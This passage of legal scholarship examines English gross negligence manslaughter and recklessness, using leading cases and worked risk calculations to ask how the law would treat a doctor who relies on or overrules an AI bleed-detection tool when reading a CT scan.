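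Most of what judges now say about "gross" goes back to the trial judge's directions in *Misra*. He told the jury that even very serious mistakes and errors of judgment were "nowhere near enough" for manslaughter. The conduct had to be "truly exceptionally bad" and had to show indifference to an obviously serious risk to the patient's life.

In *Sellu* (2016), the Court of Appeal quashed a surgeon's conviction because the trial judge had not explained the difference between a very serious lapse and conduct so bad that it was criminal. David Sellu's patient had developed a perforated bowel a few days after a knee operation. The prosecution said that Sellu had been too slow to arrange a CT scan and surgery, and a jury convicted him in 2013. He had already served his time in prison when the conviction was quashed. According to the CPS, a judge cannot just leave the jury to decide whether the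 failing was "gross" or "severe", but must help jurors understand how bad it has to be to count as criminal, and must make clear that the experts' opinions do not bind them.

The CPS guidance also describes what tends to make negligence gross. A series of serious breaches is worse than a single one, and ignoring colleagues' warnings or deliberately overriding a system that had proved to be safe counts against a doctor. Prosecutors must consider the conditions in which she was working. They may not add together the failings of several people to make one person's negligence gross, so a death caused by many small errors by different people may lead to no manslaughter charge against any individual.

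### The circularity objection

Critics say the test is circular because, under it, negligence seems to be a crime when it is bad enough to be a crime. Sir Robert Francis, a barrister who put this argument to a parliamentary committee in 2018, compared the offence with theft. Jurors in a theft trial decide facts, such as whether the defendant dishonestly took someone else's property and meant to keep it, but he argued that jurors who decide whether negligence deserves criminal punishment are making the law for that one case.

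Lord Mackay accepted in *Adomako* that the test was partly circular, but he did not think this was fatal to it. The question was one of degree, and he thought that trying to define the degree more closely would achieve only "a spurious precision".

Misra's lawyer, Michael Gledhill, turned the objection into a challenge under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 7 protects people from punishment for conduct that was not a crime at the time, and courts have read it as requiring offences to be reasonably clear. Gledhill argued that nobody can know the law in advance if jurors decide what counts as a crime. He also argued that this breached the Article 6 right to a fair trial, because a jury gives no reasons and a defendant could never learn why his conduct had been criminal.

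The Court of Appeal agreed that the argument would be compelling if juries defined the offence, but said that they do not. In its view, jurors decide whether the negligence was gross, and if it was, the law makes it a crime without the jury having to decide that separately. Judges mention criminality only to warn jurors that ordinary negligence, the kind that leads to compensation, is not enough. The jury need not give reasons because it is deciding a question of fact, and the defendant can tell from the charge and the judge's directions why the jury convicted him.

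The court also distinguished uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the verdict. The Convention requires the law to be sufficiently certain, not absolutely certain. A doctor who asked a lawyer in advance could learn that grossly negligent treatment is manslaughter if it exposes a patient to a risk of death and kills him. The lawyer could not tell her how a jury would judge a particular mistake, but the same is true of many other offences. Jurors also have to decide whether someone was dishonest, used reasonable force in self-defence, or drove far below the standard of a competent driver.

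This answers the complaint about vagueness well, since criminal law could hardly do without words like "reasonable" and "dishonest". It is less convincing on circularity. Jurors in a dangerous driving trial must decide how far below the standard is too far, but nobody asks them whether the driving deserved punishment. The sixth element in *Broughton* still refers to conduct so reprehensible that it "required criminal sanction". A juror who hears those words could understandably think she is being asked the question that the court in *Misra* said juries do not decide.

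The problem may be worse for new technology. Most jurors have some idea of what very bad driving looks like, and doctors can tell them what very bad post-operative care looks like. Jurors and doctors have much less shared experience of how far a careful doctor relies on a bleed detector, so jurors would have little to compare the defendant with.

### Guilt without awareness of the risk

Gledhill's other main argument was that a crime this serious should require a guilty state of mind. A year earlier, in *R v G*, the House of Lords had abandoned its technical definition of recklessness for criminal damage. Lord Bingham said in that case that conviction for a serious crime should depend on a culpable state of mind as well as a harmful result. Misra and Srivastava said they had not realised how ill their patient was.

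The Court of Appeal replied that the House of Lords in *Adomako* had already rejected an attempt to replace gross negligence with recklessness, and that Lord Bingham had confined his remarks to criminal damage. It accepted that *mens rea*, strictly speaking, refers to what was in the defendant's mind. But lawyers also use the term for whatever fault an offence requires, which here is gross negligence.

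This settles what the law is but doesn't explain why someone who never saw a danger deserves a manslaughter conviction. Griffiths and Sanders offer more of a justification. They concede that blaming a person for a momentary slip may be unfair, but think sustained carelessness is different, particularly when the person knows the task is dangerous. They cite the philosopher Antony Duff, who regards indifference to a foreseeable outcome as a fault in the person's attitude, even if she never thought about the outcome. On that view, Srivastava's failure to look at the observation chart of a patient he was called to see twice in one night reveals something about how much he cared, while misreading a number might not.

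The test is objective, so the prosecution need not prove the defendant's state of mind, but that state of mind is still relevant. A jury may more readily find negligence gross if the defendant knew of the risk and took it anyway. In *Rowley*, the High Court said that such evidence can also help the defence, because jurors must consider all the circumstances, including honest mistakes.

### How often doctors face prosecution

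Bawa-Garba's case led to two official reviews. The first was the Department of Health and Social Care's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018), known as the Williams review. It found that 47 healthcare professionals (37 doctors, nine nurses and an optometrist) had been prosecuted over the deaths of 38 patients since *Adomako* in 1994. Juries convicted 23 of them, and appeal courts later overturned four of the convictions, leaving 19.

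Investigations are far more common than prosecutions. The Williams review counted 151 suspected cases against healthcare professionals in which the CPS had been involved since 2013. In 85, the police took no further action after early advice from the CPS, and in another 43 the CPS decided against charges after receiving a full file. Seven led to prosecutions, with four convictions and three acquittals, and 16 were still open.

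The second review was Hamilton (2019), *Independent review of gross negligence manslaughter and culpable homicide*, which the General Medical Council commissioned. It put the number of doctors prosecuted at around one a year, out of about 250,000 licensed in the UK. It also reported research by Danielle Griffiths and Oliver Quick on 192 CPS cases from January 2007 to March 2018, of which only 6% led to charges, against ten doctors and two other professionals. The Williams review counted 15 professionals prosecuted since 2013 alone, so the 192 cases were probably not a complete set. All these counts end in 2018, before AI tools were as common in hospitals as they are now.

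Researchers disagree about whether prosecutions have become more common. Ferner and McDowell searched newspaper reports and found many more doctors charged after 1990 than in the decades before. Griffiths and Sanders think this method is unreliable because they found prosecutions that the press had never reported, but they accept that inquests and police investigations have increased.

Hamilton still found doctors badly frightened. Some reported practising defensively, or refusing to write honest reflections on their mistakes in case a prosecutor used what they wrote. An investigation can last for years even if it ends without a charge, so the low number of convictions is little comfort to a doctor under investigation. Neither review had a mandate to change the law. Many who gave evidence to Hamilton wanted the offence limited to deliberate or reckless conduct, while the senior lawyers he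 consulted thought the existing law was satisfactory if applied properly.

Griffiths and Sanders's study of 75 CPS files from 2004 to 2009 shows how prosecutors apply the offence. Only four cases led to a prosecution. Two ended in conviction and one in acquittal, and in the fourth the doctor fled the country. Another 33 cases failed because prosecutors could not prove causation, often because the patient was already so ill. In 20 they could not prove that any particular person had breached a duty, and in five the police closed the case early. In the remaining 13, prosecutors decided that the negligence was not gross.

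Griffiths and Sanders thought the negligence was clearly gross in about half of those 13 cases. Prosecutors had given weight to long shifts, understaffing and good records. One nurse had put a feeding tube into a patient's lung, following a poor practice that had developed on the ward with senior staff's approval. The nurse seems to have avoided prosecution partly because the practice was common.

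In about a quarter of the 13 cases, there was no such excuse for the mistake. Prosecutors dropped these largely because they saw incompetence rather than deliberate wrongdoing. The four cases they did pursue all appeared to involve subjective recklessness. One doctor had gone ahead with a procedure after colleagues warned against it, and another had given a patient a drug she had said she was allergic to. One prosecutor told the researchers that a jury needs "something 'dirty'" to latch on to.

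So although the offence does not require awareness of the risk, prosecutors in those years seldom brought a case without signs that the defendant was aware of it. If they still work this way, the doctor in Variant 3, who had read the notice, is more likely to be prosecuted than the doctor in Variant 2, who never opened the scan. But the Variant 2 doctor's protection depends on prosecutors' discretion, and the doctor could not rely on it in court.

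## Applying gross negligence to an opaque recommendation

The leading medical manslaughter cases involve alarms, charts and colleagues, so they do not directly show how the offence would apply to the doctor in the CT case. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* (Smith, 2024) considers gross negligence manslaughter and corporate manslaughter, the equivalent offence for organisations, where a patient dies after a clinician uses an AI system's output. It presents the risk of conviction as something everyone involved should consider before a hospital adopts such a system. For the CT doctor, the first element in dispute is breach.

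### When relying on the tool is careless

The Court of Appeal confirmed in Xiao's case that negligence has the same meaning in this offence as in a compensation claim, so civil law scholarship is a guide to breach. Berz argues that a tool's average accuracy cannot settle whether a doctor should follow it, and asks for transparency at two stages. Before a hospital adopts a tool, users need to know its purpose, its training data and where it performs badly. Once the tool is in use, each output should come with enough information for the doctor to understand it in clinical terms. That might include which patient features drove the estimate, how uncertain it is, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data.

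A doctor who follows a tool endorsed by a body such as NICE has a strong initial case that she acted reasonably. Berz imagines a tool for detecting brain tumours early that misses one, so the doctor stops investigating and the patient suffers irreversible harm. Following the tool was probably reasonable if she used it for its intended purpose and nothing about the patient contradicted its result. Her decision is harder to defend if she ignored limits stated in the manual, or if nobody had tested the tool on patients like hers.

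Berz is stricter about grave cases. If a mistake could kill and the output has no discernible reason behind it, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further. She can still rely on the output if an examination, scan or laboratory result independently supports it.

The CT tool gives only its answer, so it fails Berz's second stage completely. On this view, the doctor needed some independent support for "no bleed". In Variant 1 she had it, because the history and examination were unremarkable, and a responsible body of emergency doctors would very likely have done the same. In Variant 2 the independent evidence pointed to a bleed. In Variant 3 she knew that the tool was bad at finding this kind of bleed, so its report was poor support for sending the patient home.

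The hospital's reason for buying the tool also matters. Berz distinguishes software that improves diagnosis from software that mainly saves time, for instance by sorting a queue of scans. If the bleed detector only moved urgent scans to the top of the radiologists' list, "no bleed" would mean the scan could wait, and a doctor who took it for a diagnosis would have misused the tool.

The doctor in Variant 4 overruled the tool. Berz would impose a duty to follow a recommendation only if the tool was lawful and suitable for the patient, a professional body had endorsed it, and the doctor could interpret the output. The CT tool fails the last condition, so overruling it was not careless in itself. Departing from an endorsed tool still requires a clinical reason, and she had one because calcium is a known cause of false alarms. Her weak point is that she did not ask anyone else to look when her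 judgment conflicted with the tool's output about something that could kill the patient. Berz suggests that emergency departments could automatically send such cases to a second human reader. If the hospital had that rule and she ignored it, breach would be much easier to prove.

### *Rose* and the images nobody checked

Even a clear breach is not manslaughter unless it carried a serious, obvious and foreseeable risk of death. The leading case on foreseeability also involved a medical image that would have revealed the danger.

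On 15 February 2012, Joanne Barker took her seven-year-old son, Vincent, to a Boots optician in Ipswich for a routine eye test. An assistant photographed the backs of his eyes, and an optometrist, Honey Rose, then tested his sight. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), she wrote on his record card that he had had a few headaches over Christmas, but they had gone. She noted no concerns and set his next appointment for a year later. In July Vincent vomited at school, and he died that evening. A long-standing blockage had caused fluid to build up in his brain, and surgeons could have treated it at any time until the day he died.

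Photographs from the previous year looked normal, but those from February 2012 showed congested veins and a swollen optic nerve. The experts agreed that a competent optometrist who recognised the swelling would have referred the patient immediately. Optometrists have a statutory duty to examine the inside of the eye, partly to catch life-threatening conditions. According to the At Work Partnership's *Legal News*, Rose seems to have looked at the wrong images, perhaps another patient's.

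The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the risk would have been obvious to a competent optometrist who knew what Rose would have known if she had done her job. Under that direction, the prosecution needed little evidence beyond the photographs. The jury convicted her in July 2016, and the judge gave her a two-year suspended sentence with 200 hours of unpaid work.

A year later the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that jurors must judge the risk as it appeared at the moment of the breach, without adding what the defendant would have learned by doing the check properly. At that moment, a careful optometrist would have known only that skipping the examination might leave a dangerous condition undetected. That possibility exists in every routine eye test, and the court did not regard it as a serious and obvious risk of death. According to the Law Gazette's report, symptoms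 pointing to a life-threatening condition might have changed the result. The court stressed that it was not condoning Rose's negligence, which it called a matter for her regulator.

According to the CPS guidance, the judges worried that, without this rule, professionals would be guilty of manslaughter whenever they carelessly omitted a routine eye or blood test that would have revealed a fatal condition. The Court of Appeal repeated the rule a year later in *Winterton v Regina*.

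The rule is awkward because an optometrist who opens the right photographs, sees the swelling and does nothing could face a manslaughter charge, while one who never opens them is safe, even though the duty was meant to find such things. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, argues that the decision subtly changes the test in *Adomako*, because the risk must now have been obvious, not merely something that ought to have been obvious.

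The rule is defensible if manslaughter is meant for people who disregard a danger in front of them. It is harder to defend when someone does not look because she does not care, since this element treats her the same as someone who honestly mixed up two sets of photographs.

The parallel with an unopened CT scan is close. If the blood in Variant 1 had been plain to see and the doctor had never opened the scan, she would have been careless, perhaps very careless. But nothing else pointed to a bleed, and the jury would have to ignore what the scan showed, so she would probably escape conviction as Rose did. Her position might even be stronger than Rose's, because she also had a report of "no bleed", which a careful doctor in her place would have had too.

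Vincent came for a routine check, whereas this man came to an emergency department with a headache, and somebody thought it worth scanning his head. This difference helps the prosecution because it shows that a bleed seemed possible, but that is still some way short of a serious and obvious risk of death.

The doctor in Variant 2 cannot rely on *Rose* so easily. The CPS notes that a failure to act can still amount to manslaughter if there were other clear warnings, and here the notes already recorded a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck. The prosecution in *Misra* likewise relied on the plain signs of serious illness rather than the doctors' failure to identify a rare infection. The Variant 2 doctor would have to argue that the tool's negative report justified discounting the warning signs, and the strength of that argument depends on how much such a report reduces the risk.

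### How much risk remains after "no bleed"

The earlier calculation can be extended to the risk of death using round numbers that do not describe any real product. In this example, the tool detects 95% of bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of scans without one (its specificity). In the same example, 5% of patients like the man in Variant 1 have a bleed, and 40% of missed bleeds are fatal.

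Out of 1,000 such patients, 50 have a bleed and the tool misses 2.5 of them on average. It correctly clears 855 of the other 950. So 2.5 of about 858 "no bleed" reports are wrong, or 0.3%. The general formula, in which the prior is the chance of a bleed before the tool ran, is:

Chance of a bleed after "no bleed" = (1 − sensitivity) × prior ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prior + specificity × (1 − prior)]

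Multiplying by 40% gives a risk of death of about 0.12%, or one patient in 860.

If the warning signs in Variant 2 raise the prior to 60%, 600 of 1,000 patients have a bleed. The tool misses 30 of them and correctly clears 360 of the other 400. A "no bleed" report is then wrong in 30 of 390 cases, or 7.7% of the time, and the risk of death is about 3.1%, or one in 33. The risk is 26 times as high even though the tool and the words on the screen are the same.

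Variant 3 needs the further assumption that the tool detects only half of the bleeds described in the notice. For Variant 4, the same method gives the chance of a bleed after a positive report.

| What the doctor knew | Chance of a bleed | Risk of death if she sends him home |
|---|---|---|
| "No bleed", nothing else suspicious (Variant 1) | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| "No bleed", classic warning signs (Variant 2) | 7.7% | 3.1% |
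| "No bleed", known flaw, nothing else suspicious (Variant 3) | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| "No bleed", known flaw and classic warning signs | 45% | 18% |
| "Bleed", nothing else suspicious (Variant 4) | 33% | 13% |

*Broughton* requires a risk "much more than minimal or remote", but English judges have not said what percentage meets that standard. In *Rudling*, an earlier case that the CPS guidance quotes, the Court of Appeal said a serious risk is not the same as "an inability to eliminate a possibility". The 0.12% risk in Variant 1 looks like such a possibility, because no test brings the risk to zero.

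The 3.1% risk in Variant 2 is harder to dismiss. Risks of that size matter elsewhere in medical law. Berz cites a case in which a surgeon should have warned a patient about a 1 to 2% risk of paralysis. Rasiah (2024) reports in *Causation in homicide* that an expert at Sellu's trial put the patient's risk of death at 2.6% on the first morning, rising to 15% a day later. Neither case sets a threshold for manslaughter, and the duty to warn a patient is far less demanding than a criminal standard. Still, jurors who heard that one in 33 such patients would die could fairly call the risk much more than remote.

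The prosecution may find it harder to show that the risk was obvious, because few doctors could work out the 7.7% figure in their heads. Berz describes a well-known mistake in breast screening. If 1% of women have cancer and the test has 90% sensitivity and a 9% false alarm rate, a woman with a positive result has about a 9% chance of cancer. Her doctor may put it at 90% because they overlook how rare the disease is. The CT doctor could make the opposite mistake by treating a negative result from a tool with 95% sensitivity as proof of safety, even though the patient was already likely to have a bleed.

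The prosecution would answer that she did not need to calculate anything. A sudden, severe headache with a stiff neck is a textbook warning of a bleed, and an expert could testify that no competent doctor would rely solely on one automated result in such a case. That seems the better argument, and a judge would probably let the jury decide.

Knowledge of the tool's general error rate does little by itself to establish gross negligence. It would matter more in a civil claim, where, as Berz explains, harm can be foreseeable if the general kind of error was, even if nobody could have predicted how it would happen. Gross negligence manslaughter requires a serious and obvious risk of death. Every "no bleed" report has an error rate, as does every blood test and every radiologist's opinion. If a published error rate were enough, doctors would take a serious and obvious risk of death whenever they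 relied on a negative test for a fatal disease. The error rate becomes important when something about the patient makes the disease more likely before the test, or when the doctor knows that the tool is worse than usual at finding what this patient may have.

The notice in Variant 3 gave the doctor knowledge of the second sort. She read it before she saw the patient, so *Rose* does not prevent a jury from considering it. But on these figures, her patient's risk of death was about 1%, lower than in Variant 2, even though she knew more about the tool's faults than the Variant 2 doctor did. Knowing about a flaw makes her more blameworthy, but it does not increase the probability of a bleed.

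A notice that sat unread in her inbox would be a harder case, but it probably counts. She could argue that reading it was part of her duty, so *Rose* excludes what she would have learned from it. However, the court in *Rose* excluded information that the defendant would have gained by carrying out the neglected check, while a competent doctor would have known about the notice before the patient arrived.

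### Proving that the check would have saved him

In the CT case, treatment that night would have saved the man. Prosecutors can rarely be so sure that treatment would have prevented a death, and *Broughton* shows the certainty the law requires.

Ceon Broughton gave his girlfriend, Louella Fletcher-Michie, a drug at the Bestival festival in Dorset in September 2017, and she took it. *Causing Death by Failing to Seek Medical Help* (Storey, 2021) describes the hours that followed in nearby woods. Broughton filmed her as her condition worsened. Her mother told him by phone to take her to the medical tent, about 400 metres away, but he stayed where he was. He asked a friend to send medics but could not explain where he was. She was probably dead by 11.25 that night.

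Professor Deakin, the only expert to give evidence on causation, estimated that the victim would have had a 90% chance of survival with medical help at 9.10 pm, but he would not say beyond reasonable doubt that she would have lived. The jury convicted Broughton. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, holding that the trial judge should have stopped the case. The prosecution had to prove that help would have saved her if it had come as soon as possible after the risk of death became serious and obvious, and a 90% chance left a "realistic possibility that she would not have lived".

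The court compared this to an operation that carries a 10% risk of death. Hancox, in *Causation in Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, quotes the court's point that the patient and the surgeon could both call the chances very good, but neither could be sure. The court also rejected the prosecution's argument that depriving someone of a substantial chance of survival should be enough.

The judges said it was unhelpful to put a percentage on legal certainty. 2 Hare Court finds this somewhat ironic, because lawyers may now cite the case as authority that 90% is too low. The court did not overrule *Misra*, although an expert in that case had at one point said only that the patient would probably have survived. The jury there still had evidence on which it could be sure, because the expert later said he was as certain as one could be that proper treatment at noon on the Saturday would have worked.

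Rasiah argues that *Broughton* makes it very difficult to prosecute anyone for failing to get or give treatment, since experts can rarely be certain afterwards that treatment would have saved the patient. He contrasts it with *Wilson*, in which an uninsured driver killed a pedestrian while driving at 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone. The pedestrian might have died even at 30, but the court held that, under that statute, the driving only had to have significantly increased the risk of death. The judge in Sellu's trial similarly told the jury it could convict if the surgeon's negligence deprived the patient of a significant chance of survival.

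Storey thinks the court in *Broughton* asked the wrong question. In *Morby* (1882), the judges asked whether neglect had shortened the victim's life, which Storey distinguishes from whether treatment would have saved it. For an untreated bleed, the distinction seems to matter little, because neglect shortens a life only if treatment would have lengthened it. Rasiah's objection is stronger, but if a lost chance of survival were enough, juries would convict some doctors of killing patients who would have died anyway.

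If a doctor skips a check, the prosecution has to prove that opening the scan would have revealed the blood, that the discovery would have led to treatment in time, and that the treatment would have worked. If each step were 95% certain and independent of the others, all three together would be about 86% certain, which is below the figure that was insufficient in *Broughton*. Nobody would present this calculation to a jury, given what the court said about percentages, but a defence barrister could raise a doubt about each step.

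The first link is weaker than it looks when an AI tool is involved. A doctor who opened the scan would already have had "no bleed" on the screen, and the experienced screening readers in the NHS experiment missed most of the cancers that their AI had missed. The defence could argue that she might have missed the blood too. The prosecution has a good answer in Variant 2, because the blood was visible and she could have asked a radiologist. The defence's argument gets stronger the fainter the blood is, and it would be decisive in Variant 1, because looking at the scan would not have helped her.

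The prosecution in Variant 4 does not have to prove that first link, because the tool had already reported the bleed. The prosecution would need to show only that acting on the report would have led to treatment that saved him.

### Which conduct was gross

Variant 1 never gets as far as grossness, because the doctor's reliance on the tool was not negligent.

In Variant 2, the prosecution would say that the doctor ignored textbook signs and didn't open a scan she could have viewed in moments. The defence would say that she made one mistake on one night, with a report in front of her that answered her question. Misra and Srivastava had two days of worsening signs and several warnings from nurses. The doctor's failure was shorter and easier to understand, and a jury told that even very serious mistakes are nowhere near enough to convict would probably acquit her. The outcome might be different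 if the hospital had told staff to open every scan and she had routinely ignored the instruction.

The court in *Rose* applied its rule to grossness as well as foreseeability, so jurors could not treat the doctor's omission as worse because the blood was so plain on the scan. They would still see the scan, because the prosecution needs it to prove causation, and they would find it hard to ignore the large white patch of blood when deciding how badly the doctor behaved.

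The doctor in Variant 3 is the easiest to blame because she knew about the flaw and relied on the tool anyway. Her best defense is that the waiting room was full, since jurors must consider the conditions in which she worked. If opening the scan would have kept her from sicker patients, she made a judgment about priorities, which it would be unfair to call indifference. If opening it would have taken only a minute, this defense is weak. Her lawyers might do better to argue that a 1% risk was not serious and obvious. The clearest case for conviction would combine Variants 2 and 3, with a doctor who had read the notice, saw the warning signs and still sent the man home without looking at the scan.

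In Variant 4 the doctor examined the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion, which is the kind of error of judgment that *Misra* protects. The CPS counts deliberately overriding a system that had proved safe against a defendant. But on these figures two out of three "bleed" reports for patients like this one would be false alarms, so she had grounds for doubting the tool. She should have asked for a second opinion, and failing to do so looks like ordinary negligence.

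### Blame for following and blame for overruling

A paper by Medical Protection, which defends healthcare professionals, warns that clinicians could face allegations of negligence both for rejecting a sound output and for following a bad one (quoted by Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm). Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, fear that doctors will bear legal liability for errors they have little control over. Bartlett, in *The possibility of AI-induced medical manslaughter*, describes disagreement between clinician and system as a dilemma about what to believe.

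The worry is most realistic in civil and disciplinary proceedings. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. The General Medical Council had also received referrals about doctors misusing AI. A manslaughter charge requires much more, so a doctor who looks at the patient and the scan and has a sensible reason for her decision should be safe from one, whether she follows the tool or overrules it.

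The two choices do not carry equal risk, however. After a "no bleed" report the apparent danger is low, and under *Rose* the contents of an unopened scan cannot raise it. After a "bleed" report the warning is on the screen, and in the CT case it implies a risk of death of about 13%, before allowing for the doctor's own reading of the scan. A doctor who wanted only to avoid a manslaughter conviction would therefore act on every alarm and, unless the patient had other warning signs, would have little reason to open the scans the tool had cleared. Her reasons for opening them would have to come from concern for the patient, the threat of a civil claim, and the regulator, to which the court in *Rose* left such failures.

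## Recklessness: what the professional must have been aware of

A jury in a gross negligence case may consider whether the doctor saw the danger, but it can convict her even if she did not. If the offence required recklessness, the prosecution would have to prove that she was aware of the risk. This requirement is hard to apply to AI tools because everyone who uses one knows that it is sometimes wrong.

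### From *Cunningham* to *R v G*

In *Cunningham* (1957), a man tore a gas meter off the wall of an empty house to steal the money in the meter. Gas seeped into the house next door and partly suffocated the woman who lived there. Prosecutors charged him with "maliciously" endangering her life, and the trial judge told the jury that malicious meant wicked. The appeal judges quashed the conviction because stealing from a meter is wicked but does not show that the thief thought about anyone breathing the gas. They held that a person acts maliciously only if he intends the harm, or foresees that this particular kind of harm might happen and carries on anyway.

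The House of Lords adopted a broader definition of recklessness for criminal damage in *Caldwell* (1981), after a drunk man with a grudge set fire to a hotel. Lord Diplock held that a person was reckless if he created an obvious risk and either recognised it and carried on or gave it no thought. His reasoning, quoted in the Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), was that a man too drunk or angry to consider the risk was no less blameworthy than one who saw it and trusted to luck. *Recklessness Redefined*, an article written soon after the decision, said that the ruling, taken at face value, was a "slap-happy repudiation" of a carefully developed concept.

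Lord Diplock's definition seemed to leave out people who thought about the risk and wrongly decided there was none. Lawyers called this gap the *Caldwell* lacuna, though according to the student guide *Mens rea*, its existence was never certain. If it did exist, it would have protected a doctor who wondered whether a patient had a bleed and accepted the tool's "no bleed" report.

The definition was harsh on people who could not have seen the risk. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a 14-year-old girl of low intelligence who had been out all night poured white spirit on a shed floor and lit it. The magistrates found that the risk would not have been obvious to her even if she had thought about it. A higher court still held her guilty, because the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

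The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, thrown them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would go out. It spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. The court quashed their convictions. A person is now reckless only if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to him.

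The second half of this test applies an ordinary standard of reasonableness to the facts as the defendant saw them. The Law Commission's 1996 report proposed similar wording for an offence of reckless killing, referring to the facts as the defendant "knows or believes them to be". Too much faith in a tool would therefore help a doctor's defence. If she sincerely believes that it misses one bleed in a thousand, the jury must judge her decision on that basis, even if it really misses one in twenty.

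### The American definition

Many US states base their definition of recklessness on section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding person in her situation.

Both definitions require awareness, but the American one is harder to satisfy. *R v G* refers only to "a risk", while the Code requires a substantial one. South Australia has a similar requirement for some offences of causing harm, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on recklessness in other jurisdictions. The Code also requires a gross deviation, whereas English law requires only that taking the risk was unreasonable. A doctor who knowingly took a small risk that she could have avoided with a minute's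 work might therefore be reckless in England but not under the Code.

The Code sets no percentage for a substantial risk. Its wording also leaves some doubt about whether the defendant must realise that the risk is substantial, or only that it exists. This could matter for a doctor who knows that her tool makes mistakes but greatly underestimates how many.

### Why manslaughter moved to gross negligence

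In *Adomako*, English judges abandoned *Caldwell* recklessness and returned to gross negligence. They were not trying to make doctors easier to convict, since the *Caldwell* test was in some ways harsher.

The Law Commission explains that judges had found "gross negligence" difficult to explain to juries and had started using "reckless" to mean a high degree of negligence. In *Seymour* (1983), the House of Lords then applied the *Caldwell* definition to manslaughter by driving and, by implication, to other gross negligence manslaughter. A defendant who had created an obvious and serious risk of injury could no longer argue that his negligence was not gross. The jury could convict him whether he had deliberately taken a chance, misjudged the situation or not thought about the risk.

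The objective test of recklessness was a poor fit for medicine, where a slip with a syringe can create a risk that would be obvious to anyone who stopped to think. *Adomako* let juries consider all the circumstances again, including the kind of excuses that Prentice and Sullman's jury could not. By the time *R v G* made recklessness subjective in 2003, manslaughter had its own test, and the court in *Misra* refused to change it.

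The Court of Appeal confirmed in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000) that a jury can convict without any evidence of the defendant's state of mind. The case arose from the 1997 Southall rail crash, in which a high-speed train hit a freight train, killing seven people.

Lawyers generally agree that reckless manslaughter still exists as a separate category. But Griffiths and Sanders wrote in 2012 that there had been no reported prosecution under that label for many years, because the facts almost always fit another kind of manslaughter.

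### The Hong Kong decision

Hong Kong's highest court considered whether to require awareness in *HKSAR v Mak Wan Ling* (2019). Mak was a doctor at a beauty centre that sold healthy customers a treatment based on an experimental cancer therapy. Staff took a customer's blood, a laboratory processed it, and a doctor infused it back. In October 2012 Mak gave the treatment to Chan Yuen Lam, a woman of 46. The laboratory had not tested the product for bacteria, and it was heavily contaminated. Chan died a week later.

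*Index Cases in Hong Kong and the United Kingdom on Gross Negligence* (Or, Chau and colleagues, 2021) describes the trials. A jury convicted the owner of the business, who was sentenced to 12 years, and the laboratory technician, who was sentenced to 10, but could not agree on a verdict for Mak. Before her retrial, the trial judge ruled that the prosecution had to prove she was aware of an obvious and serious risk of death. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling and held that the prosecution did not have to prove awareness.

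Mak appealed to the Court of Final Appeal. She made the two arguments that had failed in *Misra*: that the definition of the offence was circular, and that such a serious crime should require awareness. She also pointed out that Hong Kong had adopted *R v G* for another offence. The court unanimously rejected her appeal. According to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Summary of Judicial Decision*, the judges noted that the highest courts of Canada and Australia had also kept an objective test, and they emphasised the value the law places on human life. They held that awareness is relevant if the prosecution proves it, but that the offence does not require it.

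The second jury convicted Mak, and the judge sentenced her to three and a half years in prison. He accepted that she had not been responsible for testing the blood, but said she had "placed far too much trust on others" and had not used her own judgment. She had also not properly explained the treatment's risks to Chan. But if she simply assumed that the laboratory had tested the blood, a requirement of awareness might well have led to an acquittal.

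A doctor who trusts an AI tool is in a similar position. She relies on a check she did not perform and may never think about what will happen if it fails.

### How specific the awareness must be

Every doctor who uses a bleed detector knows that it sometimes misses a bleed. If that general knowledge satisfies the awareness requirement, she consciously takes a risk each time she relies on a "no bleed" report. The requirement would then exclude almost nobody, and the verdict would depend on whether relying on the tool was reasonable, which would make recklessness very similar to negligence.

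The alternative is to require that the clinician was aware that this particular patient was in danger. If she believes the tool's output that he is not bleeding, she is not aware of any special danger to him. Under this test, a user who trusts the tool is therefore never reckless, however careless she has been.

Requiring the doctor to suspect that this particular answer is wrong seems too strict. Suppose a pharmacist knows that one tablet in a batch of 150 is poisoned, but not which one, and sells them all anyway. He has no reason to suspect any particular tablet, but he is plainly reckless towards every customer. On the figures given earlier, a "no bleed" report may also be wrong about one time in 150. But the pharmacist could throw the tablets away, whereas the doctor can't treat an emergency department full of patients without accepting some chance of error. So knowing in general that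 some reports are wrong can count as awareness of a risk, but it's usually a risk that a doctor may reasonably take.

This suggests that the jury should consider how large the defendant thought the danger was, because the prosecution must prove that she was aware of a risk and that it was unreasonable to take *that* risk. Suppose the doctor in Variant 2 never took in the notes about the sudden headache and stiff neck, and so knew only of the small chance of error that comes with any "no bleed" report. Accepting that chance was reasonable on the facts as she saw them, even though the real risk was much higher. If she did take in the notes and understood them, she knew of a much larger risk, and leaving the scan unopened would be hard to justify.

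The doctor need not have estimated the risk as a percentage, which doctors rarely do. The jury could ask whether she realised that something about this patient or this tool made the report less safe to rely on than usual.

The same approach helps with the Law Commission's 2025 example of a company whose AI system sends false information to investors. The company would surely be reckless to keep sending the messages if it knew that half of them were false, but it might not be if it knew only that the system made an occasional mistake.

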